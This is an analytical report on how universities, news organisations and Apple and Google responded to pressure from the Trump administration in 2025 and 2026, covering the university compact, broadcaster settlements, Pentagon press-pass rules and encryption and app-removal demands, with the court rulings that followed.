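Students and professors organised on all nine campuses. More than half of Dartmouth's faculty signed a petition against the compact. At Penn, nearly 2,000 people, including 676 faculty members, signed one that said the university's earlier concessions had "simply emboldened" the administration. Virginia refused hours after more than a thousand people marched to Mahoney's office. This pressure may have decided some close cases, but it cannot explain why seven universities refused and two did not. Vanderbilt never formally refused, although 84% of the more than 1,200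 students who answered a student government poll opposed the compact, according to *Vanderbilt Faculty and Students Oppose Trump Compact on Higher Education* (2025). The march at Virginia also did not stop Mahoney from signing the other agreement a few days later, after which the faculty senate passed a vote of no confidence in him.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that any university in the state that signed the compact would lose its state funding, and Democrats in Virginia made a similar threat. USC and the University of Virginia might therefore have lost more by signing than by refusing.

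### Joint statements and mutual defence

Some professors wanted universities to go much further than refusing to sign, and to promise to defend each other. In March 2025 the Rutgers University senate proposed a mutual defence compact for the Big Ten, an alliance of 18 large universities. Members would put money into a shared fund and lend lawyers to any university that the government attacked. Faculty senates at several other Big Ten universities passed similar resolutions that spring.

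This plan addressed the collective-action problem directly, because the target's peers would have paid part of the cost of fighting. But a faculty senate can only recommend such spending. Presidents and governing boards control the money, and none is publicly known to have paid into a fund. Northwestern, a Big Ten member, negotiated alone. The AAUP wrote in July 2026 that faculty organisations had started all but one of the lawsuits against the administration's campaign, which suggests that no alliance of universities had brought one.

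Joint statements attracted far more leaders because signing required less of them. More than 660 college presidents signed an April 2025 statement rejecting "undue government intrusion", but they did not promise to refuse any particular demand or to help anyone who did. Penn, Columbia, Brown, Cornell and Northwestern all settled after it appeared. On 17 October more than thirty associations opposed the compact itself in the American Council on Education's *Statement by Higher Education Associations in Opposition to Trump Administration Compact* (2025). Four universities had already refused by then, so the statement cannot explain their decisions, though it may have reassured the last three to refuse. Its clearest effect may have been to help persuade McMahon to consult an association before writing to colleges again.

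### The University of California suits

In late July 2025 the administration froze more than $580 million in research grants at UCLA, accusing the university of discriminating in admissions and tolerating antisemitism. The antisemitism complaint had some basis, since UCLA had just agreed to pay $6.45 million to settle a suit by three Jewish students and a professor over a 2024 protest camp. But Ejaz Baluch, a former Justice Department lawyer who had worked on the investigation, told reporters that officials had given his team a month to find evidence for a lawsuit whose outcome they had already decided.

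Officials then proposed a settlement in which UCLA would pay a $1 billion fine and put $172 million into a fund for people whose civil rights it had allegedly violated. The government would also get access to the university's staff, documents and data. The University of California, the ten-campus system that includes UCLA, receives about $17 billion a year in federal money. Its regents formed a group to negotiate rather than accept the proposal or sue, and they kept the government's draft secret until a faculty association obtained a court order for its release.

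Employees went to court themselves. Researchers at Berkeley had already sued in June over cancelled grants, and UCLA scientists later joined them. On 22 September Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered agencies to restore the grants. She found that the agencies had probably broken the law by suspending the grants with form letters that did not discuss the research.

The AAUP, the system's faculty associations and unions representing more than 100,000 employees filed a broader suit on 16 September. Anna Markowitz, who leads UCLA's faculty association, said they were suing because the university's leaders had not. On 14 November Lin granted them a preliminary injunction. She found that officials had "engaged in coercive and retaliatory conduct" that violated the First Amendment and the Tenth, which reserves powers to the states. She barred the government from refusing future grants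 across the board and from seeking payments from the university in connection with civil rights investigations. The employees' suit blocked the billion-dollar demand while the regents were still negotiating.

The government dropped its appeal on 13 February 2026. Eleven days later it sued the university, alleging that UCLA had allowed a hostile workplace for Jewish and Israeli employees. In the suit, the government did not seek the fine or the hiring changes that officials had demanded in 2025, and it had to prove its accusations to a judge before it could win anything.

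### Northwestern's long holdout

Northwestern University held out for almost eight months before it settled. In April 2025 the administration froze $790 million of its research money, citing the university's handling of antisemitism. Critics blamed Northwestern's president, Michael Schill, for signing an agreement with pro-Palestinian protesters in 2024 instead of calling the police. It later emerged that he had asked for police and the city's mayor had refused. Northwestern paid for some of the affected research itself and cut 425 jobs.

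On 21 April, Northwestern's faculty assembly reached a quorum for the first time in its history and voted 338 to 83 that the university should use its legal resources against unlawful federal actions. President Michael Schill did not respond to the resolution, and he resigned in September. On 15 October his interim successor, Henry Bienen, told the assembly, "I want to do a deal with the federal government." The professors then voted 595 to 4 against giving in to the compact or anything like it.

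Bienen signed a deal on 28 November, two weeks after Lin's ruling in California and almost three months after Harvard's victory. Northwestern agreed to pay $75 million and cancel the 2024 agreement with the protesters, and it got most of the frozen money back. It also accepted the government's definitions of discrimination, gender identity and merit in admissions and hiring, which the AAUP expects to lead to new complaints. Bienen called the deal "the best and most certain method" of recovering the funding. His point about certainty was reasonable, because the government had moved against Harvard's student aid and future grants within weeks of losing to it in court. The payment was also less than a tenth of the frozen sum.

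### Whether resistance depended on professors

*Extorted Compliance*, the AAUP's July 2026 report, concludes that resistance has been most effective where professors acted independently, and that "it may only have been effective" there. The AAUP was a plaintiff in the Columbia, Harvard and California suits, and it benefits if professors believe that organising works. The report's investigators were all academics, two of them at the University of California. They relied mainly on public documents and consulted AAUP chapters on several campuses. None of this makes their facts wrong, and they include several that count against their conclusion.

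| University | What professors did | What leaders did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Sued | Sued ten days later | Both won; appeal pending |
| University of California | Sued | Negotiated | Injunction; government dropped its appeal |
| Columbia | Sued | Settled | Judge dismissed the faculty suit |
| Northwestern | Voted 595 to 4 against giving in | Settled | Paid $75 million |
| Princeton | No suit | Neither sued nor settled | Half the money restored |
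| George Mason | Supported the president | Left the proposed agreement unsigned | No deal |

California is the AAUP's best evidence because employees there sued and won without their employer. Harvard is weaker evidence because the university also sued. Princeton is a counterexample because it recovered half of its $210 million without a lawsuit or a deal, and the AAUP itself complains that Princeton has no faculty senate. At George Mason, a public university in Virginia, the president refused to apologise for his diversity policies, and his faculty senate backed him. But the governing board could not have approved an agreement, because Virginia Democrats had blocked so many appointments that it lacked a quorum. The California State University system also sued on its own, in March 2026, over demands about a transgender athlete at San José State.

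The evidence suggests that professors and unions changed the outcome when they won a court order that bound the government, as they did in California. Leaders who wanted a deal could ignore votes and petitions, which were not binding. Columbia's professors also sued, but they lost for lack of standing. The California plaintiffs included unions from across the university system and argued that the cuts threatened employees on every campus, which may have given them a stronger claim to standing.

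## Broadcasters that settled and newsrooms that refused

The owners of ABC and CBS each agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump, ABC's in December 2024 and CBS's in July 2025. In October 2025 the news divisions of both networks joined nearly every other large newsroom in refusing to accept new rules for reporters at the Pentagon. Character alone does not explain well why the same companies settled the lawsuits but refused the rules.

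### Two lawsuits and two payments

In March 2024 George Stephanopoulos, an ABC News anchor, said repeatedly on air that juries had found Trump liable for rape. A New York jury had found that Trump sexually abused the writer E. Jean Carroll and defamed her, but not that he raped her under the state's legal definition at the time. Trump sued ABC for defamation in a federal court in Florida.

Lawyers disagreed about how strong his claim was. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", which means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. ABC had a good defense because the judge in Carroll's case had written that the jury's finding amounted to rape as many people use the word. Many media lawyers expected ABC to win if it kept fighting. But in July 2024 the Florida judge had refused to dismiss the suit, and a jury might not have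 forgiven an experienced anchor for misstating a verdict. On 13 December a magistrate judge ordered Trump and Stephanopoulos to testify under oath the following week.

The parties settled the next day. ABC agreed to give $15 million to a foundation for Trump's presidential library and museum, pay $1 million of his legal fees and publish a note of regret. Trump had won the election but would not take office for another five weeks, so no agency had yet made a demand. The prospect of dealing with his regulators for four years may have influenced ABC's owner, Disney, but an ordinary wish to avoid a risky trial would also explain the settlement.

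The suit against CBS was much weaker. In October 2024 the network broadcast one part of Kamala Harris's answer to a question about Israel on *Face the Nation* and a different part on *60 Minutes*. Trump accused CBS of editing the interview to help Harris, his opponent in the election. He sued in Texas, mainly under a state law that protects consumers from deceptive sellers, and asked for $10 billion, which he later raised to $20 billion. First Amendment lawyers widely called the claim baseless, because choosing which part of an answer to broadcast is ordinary editing, which the Constitution protects. The full transcript, which CBS published in February 2025, showed that both clips came from the same answer.

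Paramount, which owned CBS, also needed government approval for its merger with the film company Skydance, a deal worth about $8 billion that the companies had agreed to in 2024. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had to approve the merger because it would put CBS's local stations under new control. In January 2025 the FCC dismissed a complaint about the Harris interview, but Brendan Carr revived it within days, after Trump made him the agency's chairman.

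Two senior people at CBS left before the company settled. Bill Owens, the executive producer of *60 Minutes*, resigned in April and told his staff he could no longer run the programme independently. Wendy McMahon, the head of CBS News, resigned in May and said she and the company disagreed about the way forward. Three senators warned Paramount that month that paying Trump to win approval for the merger might break bribery law.

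Paramount settled at the start of July. The $16 million would cover Trump's legal fees and a contribution to his future library. The company did not apologise, but it agreed that *60 Minutes* would publish transcripts of its interviews with presidential candidates. About three weeks later the FCC approved the merger by two votes to one. Skydance had promised the commission in writing that it would:

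- run no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes;
- offer news and entertainment from a range of political viewpoints;
- employ an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias.

Carr said Americans no longer trusted the national news media and that these promises would help. Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against the merger, objected that the government was taking control of editorial decisions as it never had before. Carr had said Trump's lawsuit played no part in the FCC's review, and no public document shows that anyone made approval depend on the payment. The main evidence for a connection is that Paramount was waiting for a decision worth far more than $16 million when it paid that amount to end a claim it had called meritless.

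### How a parent company exposes its newsroom

A company that owns only a newspaper can judge a weak lawsuit mostly by the legal costs and the chance of losing. A conglomerate also has to consider every other business that the government could help or harm. Suppose a hypothetical merger would make a company's owners $1 billion richer. A $16 million payment then pays for itself if it raises the chance of approval by 1.6 percentage points, even if the company is certain to win in court.

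The newsroom gets little of that gain and suffers most of the damage, because viewers and sources may trust it less and experienced producers may leave. But the parent company controls the lawsuit. Shari Redstone, who controlled Paramount through her family's holding company, had an unusually large interest in a quick approval because Skydance had agreed to buy the holding company for about $2.4 billion. She reportedly stepped back from the settlement talks.

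Later changes at CBS are harder to attribute to the government. Two weeks after the settlement, the network announced that it would end *The Late Show*, whose host, Stephen Colbert, had just called the payment a "big fat bribe" on air. CBS said the decision was purely financial, and the programme was reportedly losing about $40 million a year. The new owners appointed a former head of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organisation, as ombudsman. They also made Bari Weiss, the founder of the opinion and news site The Free Press, editor-in-chief of CBS News. They might have wanted to change CBS News in this direction even without government pressure.

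### Jimmy Kimmel's suspension and return

Disney gave way to a different kind of pressure in September 2025 and changed its mind within a week. The conservative activist Charlie Kirk had been shot dead on 10 September. Five days later Jimmy Kimmel, host of a late-night comedy show on ABC, said that Trump's supporters were trying to portray the accused killer "as anything other than one of them". The next day prosecutors published evidence that pointed the other way, including a statement by the accused man's mother that he had moved to the left.

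On 17 September Carr discussed the remark on a podcast. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said, adding that companies could act on Kimmel or the FCC would have more work to do. He also encouraged local stations to stop carrying the programme.

Most ABC stations belong to other companies, and two of the largest owners acted that day. Nexstar, which had about 30 ABC stations, said it would stop showing Kimmel. It was seeking the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion purchase of a rival, Tegna, but said it had made its decision without any contact with the FCC. After Nexstar's announcement that it would drop the show, ABC suspended it indefinitely. Sinclair, which had even more ABC stations, said it wanted Kimmel to apologise and donate to Kirk's family and his organisation.

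Carr argued that broadcasters use public airwaves and must serve the public interest, and that local stations may reject national programmes their viewers dislike. Both points have a basis in broadcasting law. He later denied making a threat and blamed the suspension on Kimmel's ratings. But Carr had regulatory power over the companies he was addressing, and he mentioned consequences if they did nothing. Both are among the signs of informal coercion that courts look for. ABC did not sue, so no judge applied that test to his words.

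Unions for writers, actors and other entertainment workers quickly condemned the suspension, and writers picketed Disney's headquarters. More than 400 performers and artists signed an open letter organised by the American Civil Liberties Union. Viewers urged each other to cancel their Disney streaming subscriptions. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who disliked Kimmel's remark, compared Carr's language to a mafia boss's.

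ABC brought Kimmel back on 23 September. About 6.3 million people watched that broadcast, more than three times his usual audience, although stations reaching almost a quarter of American homes did not show it. Nexstar and Sinclair gave in three days later and resumed airing the show, without the apology and donation Sinclair had asked for.

Customers and performers plausibly changed Disney's decision, but nobody outside the company can show it. Antenna, a firm that tracks subscriptions, estimated that the monthly cancellation rate in September doubled from 4% to 8% at Disney+ and from 5% to 10% at Hulu. New subscriptions also rose, and Disney announced a price increase on the day Kimmel returned, so the boycott may not account for all of the cancellations. Disney said only that it had held "thoughtful conversations" with Kimmel. Still, the suspension brought a penalty that the lawsuit settlements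 did not. Millions of people could quickly and easily cancel their subscriptions, and the actors and writers Disney depends on could refuse to work with it.

### The Associated Press and the Gulf of Mexico

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies thousands of outlets, refused a White House demand to adopt a new name for the Gulf of Mexico. On his first day in office, Trump ordered the government to call it the Gulf of America. The AP said it would mention the new name but keep using the one the gulf had carried for more than 400 years, because readers around the world had to recognise it. On 11 February 2025 the White House told the agency to change its style or lose access to an Oval Office event, and then turned its reporter away. Three days later officials made the ban indefinite and extended it to Air Force One, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *AP reporters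 barred from White House events over editorial style policy* (2025).

Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, told the AP by email that White House officials had singled it out because so many other writers follow its stylebook. If the AP had changed the name, much of the American press might have done the same without further threats.

The AP sued on 21 February. District judge Trevor McFadden refused to issue an emergency order three days later, though he said the ban "seems pretty clearly viewpoint discrimination", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *The Associated Press v. Budowich* (2025). On 8 April he granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the White House could exclude all journalists, but held that it could not admit some and exclude others because of their views.

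About thirteen journalists follow the president each day as a "pool" that reports for the rest of the press, and one place had always gone to the AP, Reuters or Bloomberg. On 15 April the White House abolished that reserved place, which also hurt Reuters and Bloomberg, although neither had sued. The AP asked McFadden to enforce his order. He declined, saying, "I don't intend to micromanage the White House," as Straight Arrow News reported in *Judge won't enforce Oval Office access for the AP*. He added that repeated exclusion of the AP might later be evidence of discrimination.

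On 6 June the D.C. Circuit suspended most of the injunction by two votes to one. Judges Neomi Rao and Gregory Katsas, both Trump appointees, reasoned that the Oval Office, Air Force One and Trump's Florida home are the president's own workspaces, not places opened for private speech, so he could choose which journalists to admit there, even by viewpoint. They left in place the AP's access to the East Room, a large hall for public events. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote in dissent that her colleagues had invented an exception to the First Amendment that even the government had not proposed. The full court left the suspension in place on 22 July and scheduled argument in the main appeal for 24 November. Those rulings settled only whether the ban could continue during the appeal, but that matters a great deal to a news agency, which cannot later photograph the events it missed.

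In February, more than 30 news organisations signed a letter to the White House supporting the AP, and in October 46 joined a court brief in its support. But none of the main pool members appears to have given up its own place in protest. A boycott would have been expensive, because any outlet that stayed could have sold the pictures and reports the others lacked. In April, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the four seats for photographers were going to Reuters, The New York Times, Getty and Agence France-Presse.

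### The Pentagon rules and the joint refusal

For decades, reporters had needed only a background check and a letter from their employer to get a Pentagon pass. In September 2025, seven months after the AP's suit, the Department of Defense circulated new rules, and in October it told every pass holder to sign a form by the 15th or lose the pass. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026) sets out these facts, which the two sides did not dispute.

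Journalists who signed the form acknowledged that they had read and understood the rules, "even if I do not necessarily agree" with them, and gave up no legal rights. But the rules let officials treat a journalist as a "security or safety risk" for soliciting information that the department had not approved for release, even if it was unclassified. The department recognises 113 categories of controlled but unclassified information, and a reporter who asks a question usually can't know whether the answer falls into one of them.

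Reporters had time to learn that they agreed. The Reporters Committee wrote to the Pentagon about the draft in September, and several outlets negotiated over the wording and warned officials that their journalists could not sign it. Most pass holders then refused to sign, including those from the Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and CNN. ABC News and CBS News refused in a joint statement with three other television news organisations. Conservative outlets such as Fox News, Newsmax, the Washington Examiner and the Daily Caller also refused, so the refusal is hard to treat as partisan.

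The Pentagon announced a replacement press corps a week later. The people and outlets with new passes included:

- Laura Loomer, an activist who supports Trump;
- Matt Gaetz, a former congressman who works for the channel One America News;
- James O'Keefe, who founded Project Veritas, a group known for secret recordings;
- Mike Lindell, the head of a pillow company;
- Timcast Media, whose owner, Tim Pool, said it was "not an investigative news organization".

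The department soon applied its rules unevenly. Officials called Loomer's request for tips a general appeal that the Constitution protected, but they said a similar tip line at The Washington Post broke the rules because it was aimed at military staff.

### The Times's lawsuits

The New York Times and its reporter Julian Barnes sued on 4 December 2025, and Judge Paul Friedman ruled for them in March 2026. He found that the department's press-pass rules violated the Fifth Amendment because they were so vague that journalists could not tell which ordinary reporting would make them lose their passes. He found that the rules also violated the First Amendment because their purpose was to replace disfavoured journalists with ones who were, in a press secretary's words, "on board and willing to serve". The government pointed out that Fox News and Newsmax had also refused to sign. Friedman answered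 that the department was discriminating by editorial approach rather than party, against outlets that would not limit themselves to favourable stories.

The Pentagon issued new restrictions on the next working day, and the dispute has gone back and forth since.

| Pentagon's action | What the courts did |
|---|---|
| October 2025: requires reporters to accept the new rules | 20 March 2026: Friedman strikes down the main provisions and restores seven Times passes |
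| 23 March 2026: closes the reporters' offices and bans entry without an appointment and an escort | 9 April: Friedman blocks the changes for the Times; 27 April: the D.C. Circuit lets the escort rule return during the appeal |
| Keeps the escort rule | 30 June: Friedman blocks it in a new suit; 16 July: the D.C. Circuit lets it stand again |

The D.C. Circuit's April decision rested mainly on procedure. The majority thought the escort rule probably fell outside Friedman's first order, which had not mentioned escorts. The Times therefore filed a second suit in May, and Friedman found in his June opinion, *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026), that the rule was probably retaliation. In July the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon again, by two votes to one, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026). A Times spokesperson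 called that order an interim decision and noted that the court had agreed to speed up the appeal, as reported in Singh's *US appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for journalists* (2026).

### The government's case on access and security

The government argued in all these disputes that entry to its buildings is a privilege. Congress has put the secretary of defense in charge of protecting the Pentagon, and officials said they could have barred reporters entirely. Friedman thought this was irrelevant and held that once the government admits journalists, its restrictions must be reasonable and viewpoint-neutral. The D.C. Circuit's order in the AP case narrows that principle for the president's own rooms.

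The Pentagon also made a factual argument for requiring escorts. Sean Parnell, its chief spokesman, testified that before October 2025 journalists had regularly contacted the press office about sensitive or classified information they had obtained. After most of them gave up their passes, these contacts "dropped dramatically". He concluded that reporters who walked the corridors alone could watch officials' patterns of activity and work out whom to ask and when. Another official testified that sixty reporters had attended events under the new system and that nobody had missed one for lack of an escort.

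Friedman found several problems with this explanation:

- The Pentagon had not mentioned patterns of activity when it announced the escort rule. It offered the explanation only after he had rejected an earlier one.
- The replacement press corps had walked around without escorts for months, and officials had not objected.
- Fewer calls to the press office do not prove fewer leaks. The Times submitted evidence that it had obtained no less non-public information since October.
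- Cleaners, contractors and restaurant staff still moved around the building unescorted and could watch officials just as easily.

The department had also conceded in the first case that the regular presence of pass holders posed no security or safety risk. These points make Parnell's account look like an after-the-fact explanation. Still, a reporter with daily access to a building could plausibly learn more secrets than one without it, and the D.C. Circuit majority accepted in April that the escort rule served important national security interests. The judges disagree mainly about how closely a court should examine a security claim when officials have also called the same reporters "garbage".

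The White House used a security argument again in September 2026. On Friday 18 September, Trump said he would bar CNN, MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) and Politico because of reporting he considered false, and by the next day guards were turning their reporters away (Noveck, *MS NOW, CNN, Politico say their journalists were denied access*). The three outlets sued the following Monday. The administration then cited national security concerns about coverage of the Iran war and Trump's new ballroom (Boggs, 2026, *White House claims national security concerns behind press access ban*).

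A judge restored the outlets' access that Thursday under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure, according to Law360's *White House Must Restore Press Passes To CNN, Others*. After the AP's setback, that guarantee is probably a stronger legal basis than the First Amendment. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit held that the White House could not refuse a magazine reporter a pass for unexplained "reasons of security", and in 2020 it ruled against the month-long suspension of another reporter who had received no fair warning. At an October hearing the outlets' lawyer argued that Trump's comments showed he simply wanted "good press", according to Law360's *Trump's Comments Fuel Challenge To White House Press Ban*. The judge kept the ban blocked, as Associated Press' *Judge blocks Trump administration from banning CNN, MS NOW and Politico* (2026) reported that month.

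### Ownership, stakes and the price of refusing together

| News organisation | Ownership in 2025 | Main thing at stake | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | Disney, a conglomerate with no controlling family | A jury verdict and relations with regulators | Settled |
| CBS News | Paramount, a conglomerate that the Redstone family controlled until August | An $8 billion merger | Settled |
| Associated Press | Non-profit cooperative of news organisations | Access to the president | Refused and sued |
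| The New York Times | Public company whose board the Sulzberger family controls | Pentagon passes | Refused and sued |
| CNN | Warner Bros. Discovery, a conglomerate | Pentagon passes | Refused |
| Fox News | Fox Corporation, which the Murdoch family controls | Pentagon passes | Refused |

Families controlled both Paramount and the Times, so family control does not explain why Paramount settled and the Times refused. A family's plans for the business may matter more. The Redstones were selling Paramount, while the Sulzbergers have run the Times for more than a century, mainly as a newspaper company. Its other products, such as games and recipes, need no federal licence. The AP also had no merger or broadcasting licence to lose. It sells news to outlets of every political leaning in many countries, so adopting a name on a president's orders could have damaged its business.

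The companies' potential losses explain their choices better than their ownership does. ABC News, CBS News and CNN all belonged to conglomerates when they refused to sign the Pentagon's form, but the Pentagon threatened them only with the loss of building passes. To settle Trump's lawsuits, the broadcasters paid money, and CBS also made a promise about transcripts. The Pentagon, however, wanted reporters to accept rules under which it could punish them for asking questions. An editor could consider the payments merely regrettable but the form impossible to sign.

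Refusing together also reduced the harm to each newsroom. A newspaper that gives up its pass alone loses stories to its rivals, but when almost all of its rivals leave on the same day, none of them gains an advantage. The replacement press corps posed little threat, because few readers would drop the Times or The Wall Street Journal for Timcast. As with the universities and the compact, a shared deadline and an unattractive offer helped a large group act at once. The reporters had an advantage over the universities because they had compared their objections before the deadline and most knew that others would refuse.

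Refusing still limited coverage. Times reporters missed a Pentagon press conference about military strikes on Venezuela and Venezuelan boats, and Barnes said that covering the department became slower and harder. The walkout did not win back any passes. That took a lawsuit, which the Times paid for and which the Pentagon Press Association and two dozen other media groups supported with briefs. Friedman struck down the rules for every journalist but ordered the Pentagon to restore only the Times's passes.

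By June 2026 the Pentagon had approved new passes for several other organisations, including the AP, CNN, CBS News and The Washington Post, but their journalists had not collected them. Under the escort rule, reporters need a separate appointment for each conversation and must leave the building when it ends. Barnes told the court that going there was now "rarely worthwhile".

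## Apple and Google: encryption, app removals and a weapons pledge

Like ABC and CBS, Apple has not responded to every demand in the same way. It refused a US court order in 2016, partly complied with a secret British order in 2025, and later that year removed an app on the same day the US Justice Department asked it to. Google dropped a military contract in 2018 after its staff protested, but by 2026 it was signing much larger ones despite protests. A change of leader does not explain these differences, because Tim Cook ran Apple and Sundar Pichai ran Google for all of these decisions.

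### The locked iPhone of 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI found an iPhone that the county had issued to the husband, but the agency did not have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. Apple had already handed over the phone's online backups, which it could read, but the latest was from about six weeks before the attack.

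On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off the erase function, remove the delays between passcode guesses and let the FBI enter guesses by computer. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which allows courts to issue orders that help carry out their other decisions.

Cook refused in a public letter. Apple argued that Congress had never given courts such a power, that forcing engineers to write code was compelled speech, and that police would soon want the same software for many other phones. The government also had a good case, because it had a warrant, the county had consented to the search, and Apple could have kept the software on its own premises. In a Pew Research Center poll that month, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should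 not.

Google, Microsoft, Facebook and dozens of other companies and groups supported Apple in court. A judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar government request in a drug case. The day before the California hearing, the Justice Department asked for a delay. A week later it dropped the case because an outside contractor had opened the phone. Apple kept its commitment, but no appeals court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

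### Britain's secret order

Apple normally holds the keys to its customers' iCloud backups, so it can give readable copies to police who have a warrant. In December 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys for most data on the customer's own devices, so Apple has no readable copy of that data to hand over.

In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a "technical capability notice". Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, such a notice can require a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations, and the company is not allowed to reveal it. The Washington Post reported the notice on 7 February. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, though The Record pointed out that Apple could not legally have confirmed that a notice was the reason. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses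 Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* mentions a court filing under which the order would cover iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

Apple wrote on its support page that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would. It kept that promise when it withdrew the setting, but gave way on offering British customers its strongest protection. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have complied in effect, since it can still read the backups of British customers who never turned the setting on. Fifteen categories of iCloud data remain end-to-end encrypted by default, so only the user can read them.

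The British government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, parcel or car, and that the same should apply to online data. In *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, Martin (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Apple had helped police lawfully for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Police say encryption hampers their work on child sexual abuse in particular. If Apple cannot read what is on its servers, any check for illegal images has to happen on the customer's device. Martin notes that Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it the next year after criticism.

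Apple also had support from the US government. Trump compared the British order to something you hear about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review of it. On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Six weeks later the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a second order in September, and Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* says it targeted British users. Two senior British officials told the newspaper that the US was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. US pressure seems to have largely stopped once Americans were protected.

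### Where the British dispute stands

Apple challenged the first notice in early 2025 at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears claims about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the claim's existence secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025 and named the parties. It later planned a seven-day hearing based on "assumed facts", which would have let lawyers argue in public about a notice that nobody had confirmed. The tribunal never held that hearing on Apple's claim, because it dismissed the claim after the first notice was withdrawn.

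Apple began a second claim in July 2026. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple questions whether the Act can be used to regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty are bringing their own challenge with two individuals.

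The Home Office still refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator, the ICO, upheld that refusal in a freedom of information case, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). But on 19 November the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* reported that the judges thought the newspapers had learned of the orders from private government briefings, so confirmation would do little or no harm.

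The contents of the notice are still secret, and no court has decided whether it is lawful. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), wrote that the parties expected to agree on a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Until then new British users cannot turn on the setting. Those who already had it will eventually have to turn it off to keep using their iCloud accounts, but Apple had set no deadline by 19 November.

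### ICEBlock and Eyes Up

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people anonymously report sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, claimed more than a million users. On 2 October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said her department had contacted Apple "demanding" that it remove the app. Apple emailed Aaron the same day to say it had removed ICEBlock because of new information from law enforcement, according to Fortune (2025).

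The government argued that the apps endangered its agents. Eight days earlier, a gunman had fired on an ICE building in Dallas, killing two detainees. Officials said he was aiming at agents and had used similar apps in the days before the attack, DW reported. Apple also publicly cited "safety risks", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging* (2025). Aaron and other developers replied that people have a First Amendment right to record what officers do in public, and that most users were trying to protect themselves.

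Apple also removed Eyes Up, though the safety argument for removing it is much weaker. Its creator, Mark Hodges, says it archives videos of ICE operations, checks them before publication and gives no live locations. Apple reviewed and approved the app in August 2025, but in October it decided that the same app broke a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content".

Facebook had disabled Kassandra Rosado's group about ICE sightings, and she and Hodges's company sued the government in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Jorge Alonso's April ruling. Alonso first had to decide whether the government had caused the removals or the companies had acted on their own judgment. He pointed out that both companies had previously found the material acceptable, that they changed their minds straight after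 officials contacted them, and that the officials publicly took credit. He then found that officials had demanded removal rather than requested it and had hinted at prosecution, and that this was probably unlawful coercion under *Vullo* and earlier cases.

The government agreed on 12 November 2026 to make Alonso's order permanent, according to *VICTORY*, an announcement by FIRE, the free-speech group that represented the plaintiffs. The order binds only the government, and The Indiana Lawyer noted after the April ruling that the companies could decide whether to restore the material. Apple had rejected Hodges's appeal, and in mid-November the app was still available on Google's store, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). Apple does not appear to have restored the app.

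Aaron sued separately in December 2025. A week after Alonso's ruling, the government argued in *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that Aaron had no standing to bring a coercion claim. His case appears to still be open.

Google's role is less clear. Reuters' *Apple removes ICE-tracking apps after US gov request* (2025) reports that Google removed similar apps on the same day as Apple but said the Justice Department had not approached it. But Bondi later said that "we had Apple and Google take down the ICEBlock apps". If Google's account is right, it either applied its own rules or removed the apps in anticipation of a request without saying so.

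### Why Apple's answers differed

| | iPhone, 2016 | British backups, 2025 | ICEBlock, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the demand | Public court order | Secret notice under a statute | Demand by the attorney general, without a court order |
| What compliance required | New software to weaken a phone's security | Continued access to customers' data | Removing an app from a store |
| Chance to fight in the open | Full | Limited | Apple could refuse, but had no order to appeal against |
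| Apple's response | Refused | Withdrew the feature and sued | Complied the same day |

Product design determined how much work compliance would take. In 2016 Apple would have had to assign engineers to attack its own security, which it could publicly describe as something no company should have to do. Removing an app took almost no work, because Apple controls which apps its American customers can install from its store. A company that keeps such control will receive requests to use it. In 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track police, after criticism in Chinese state media. Apple said then, too, that the app endangered officers.

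By contrast, a company that does not hold its customers' encryption keys cannot hand them over. But this protects customers only while the law allows companies to design their encryption this way. Britain's notice targeted that design, and Apple could comply simply by no longer offering it.

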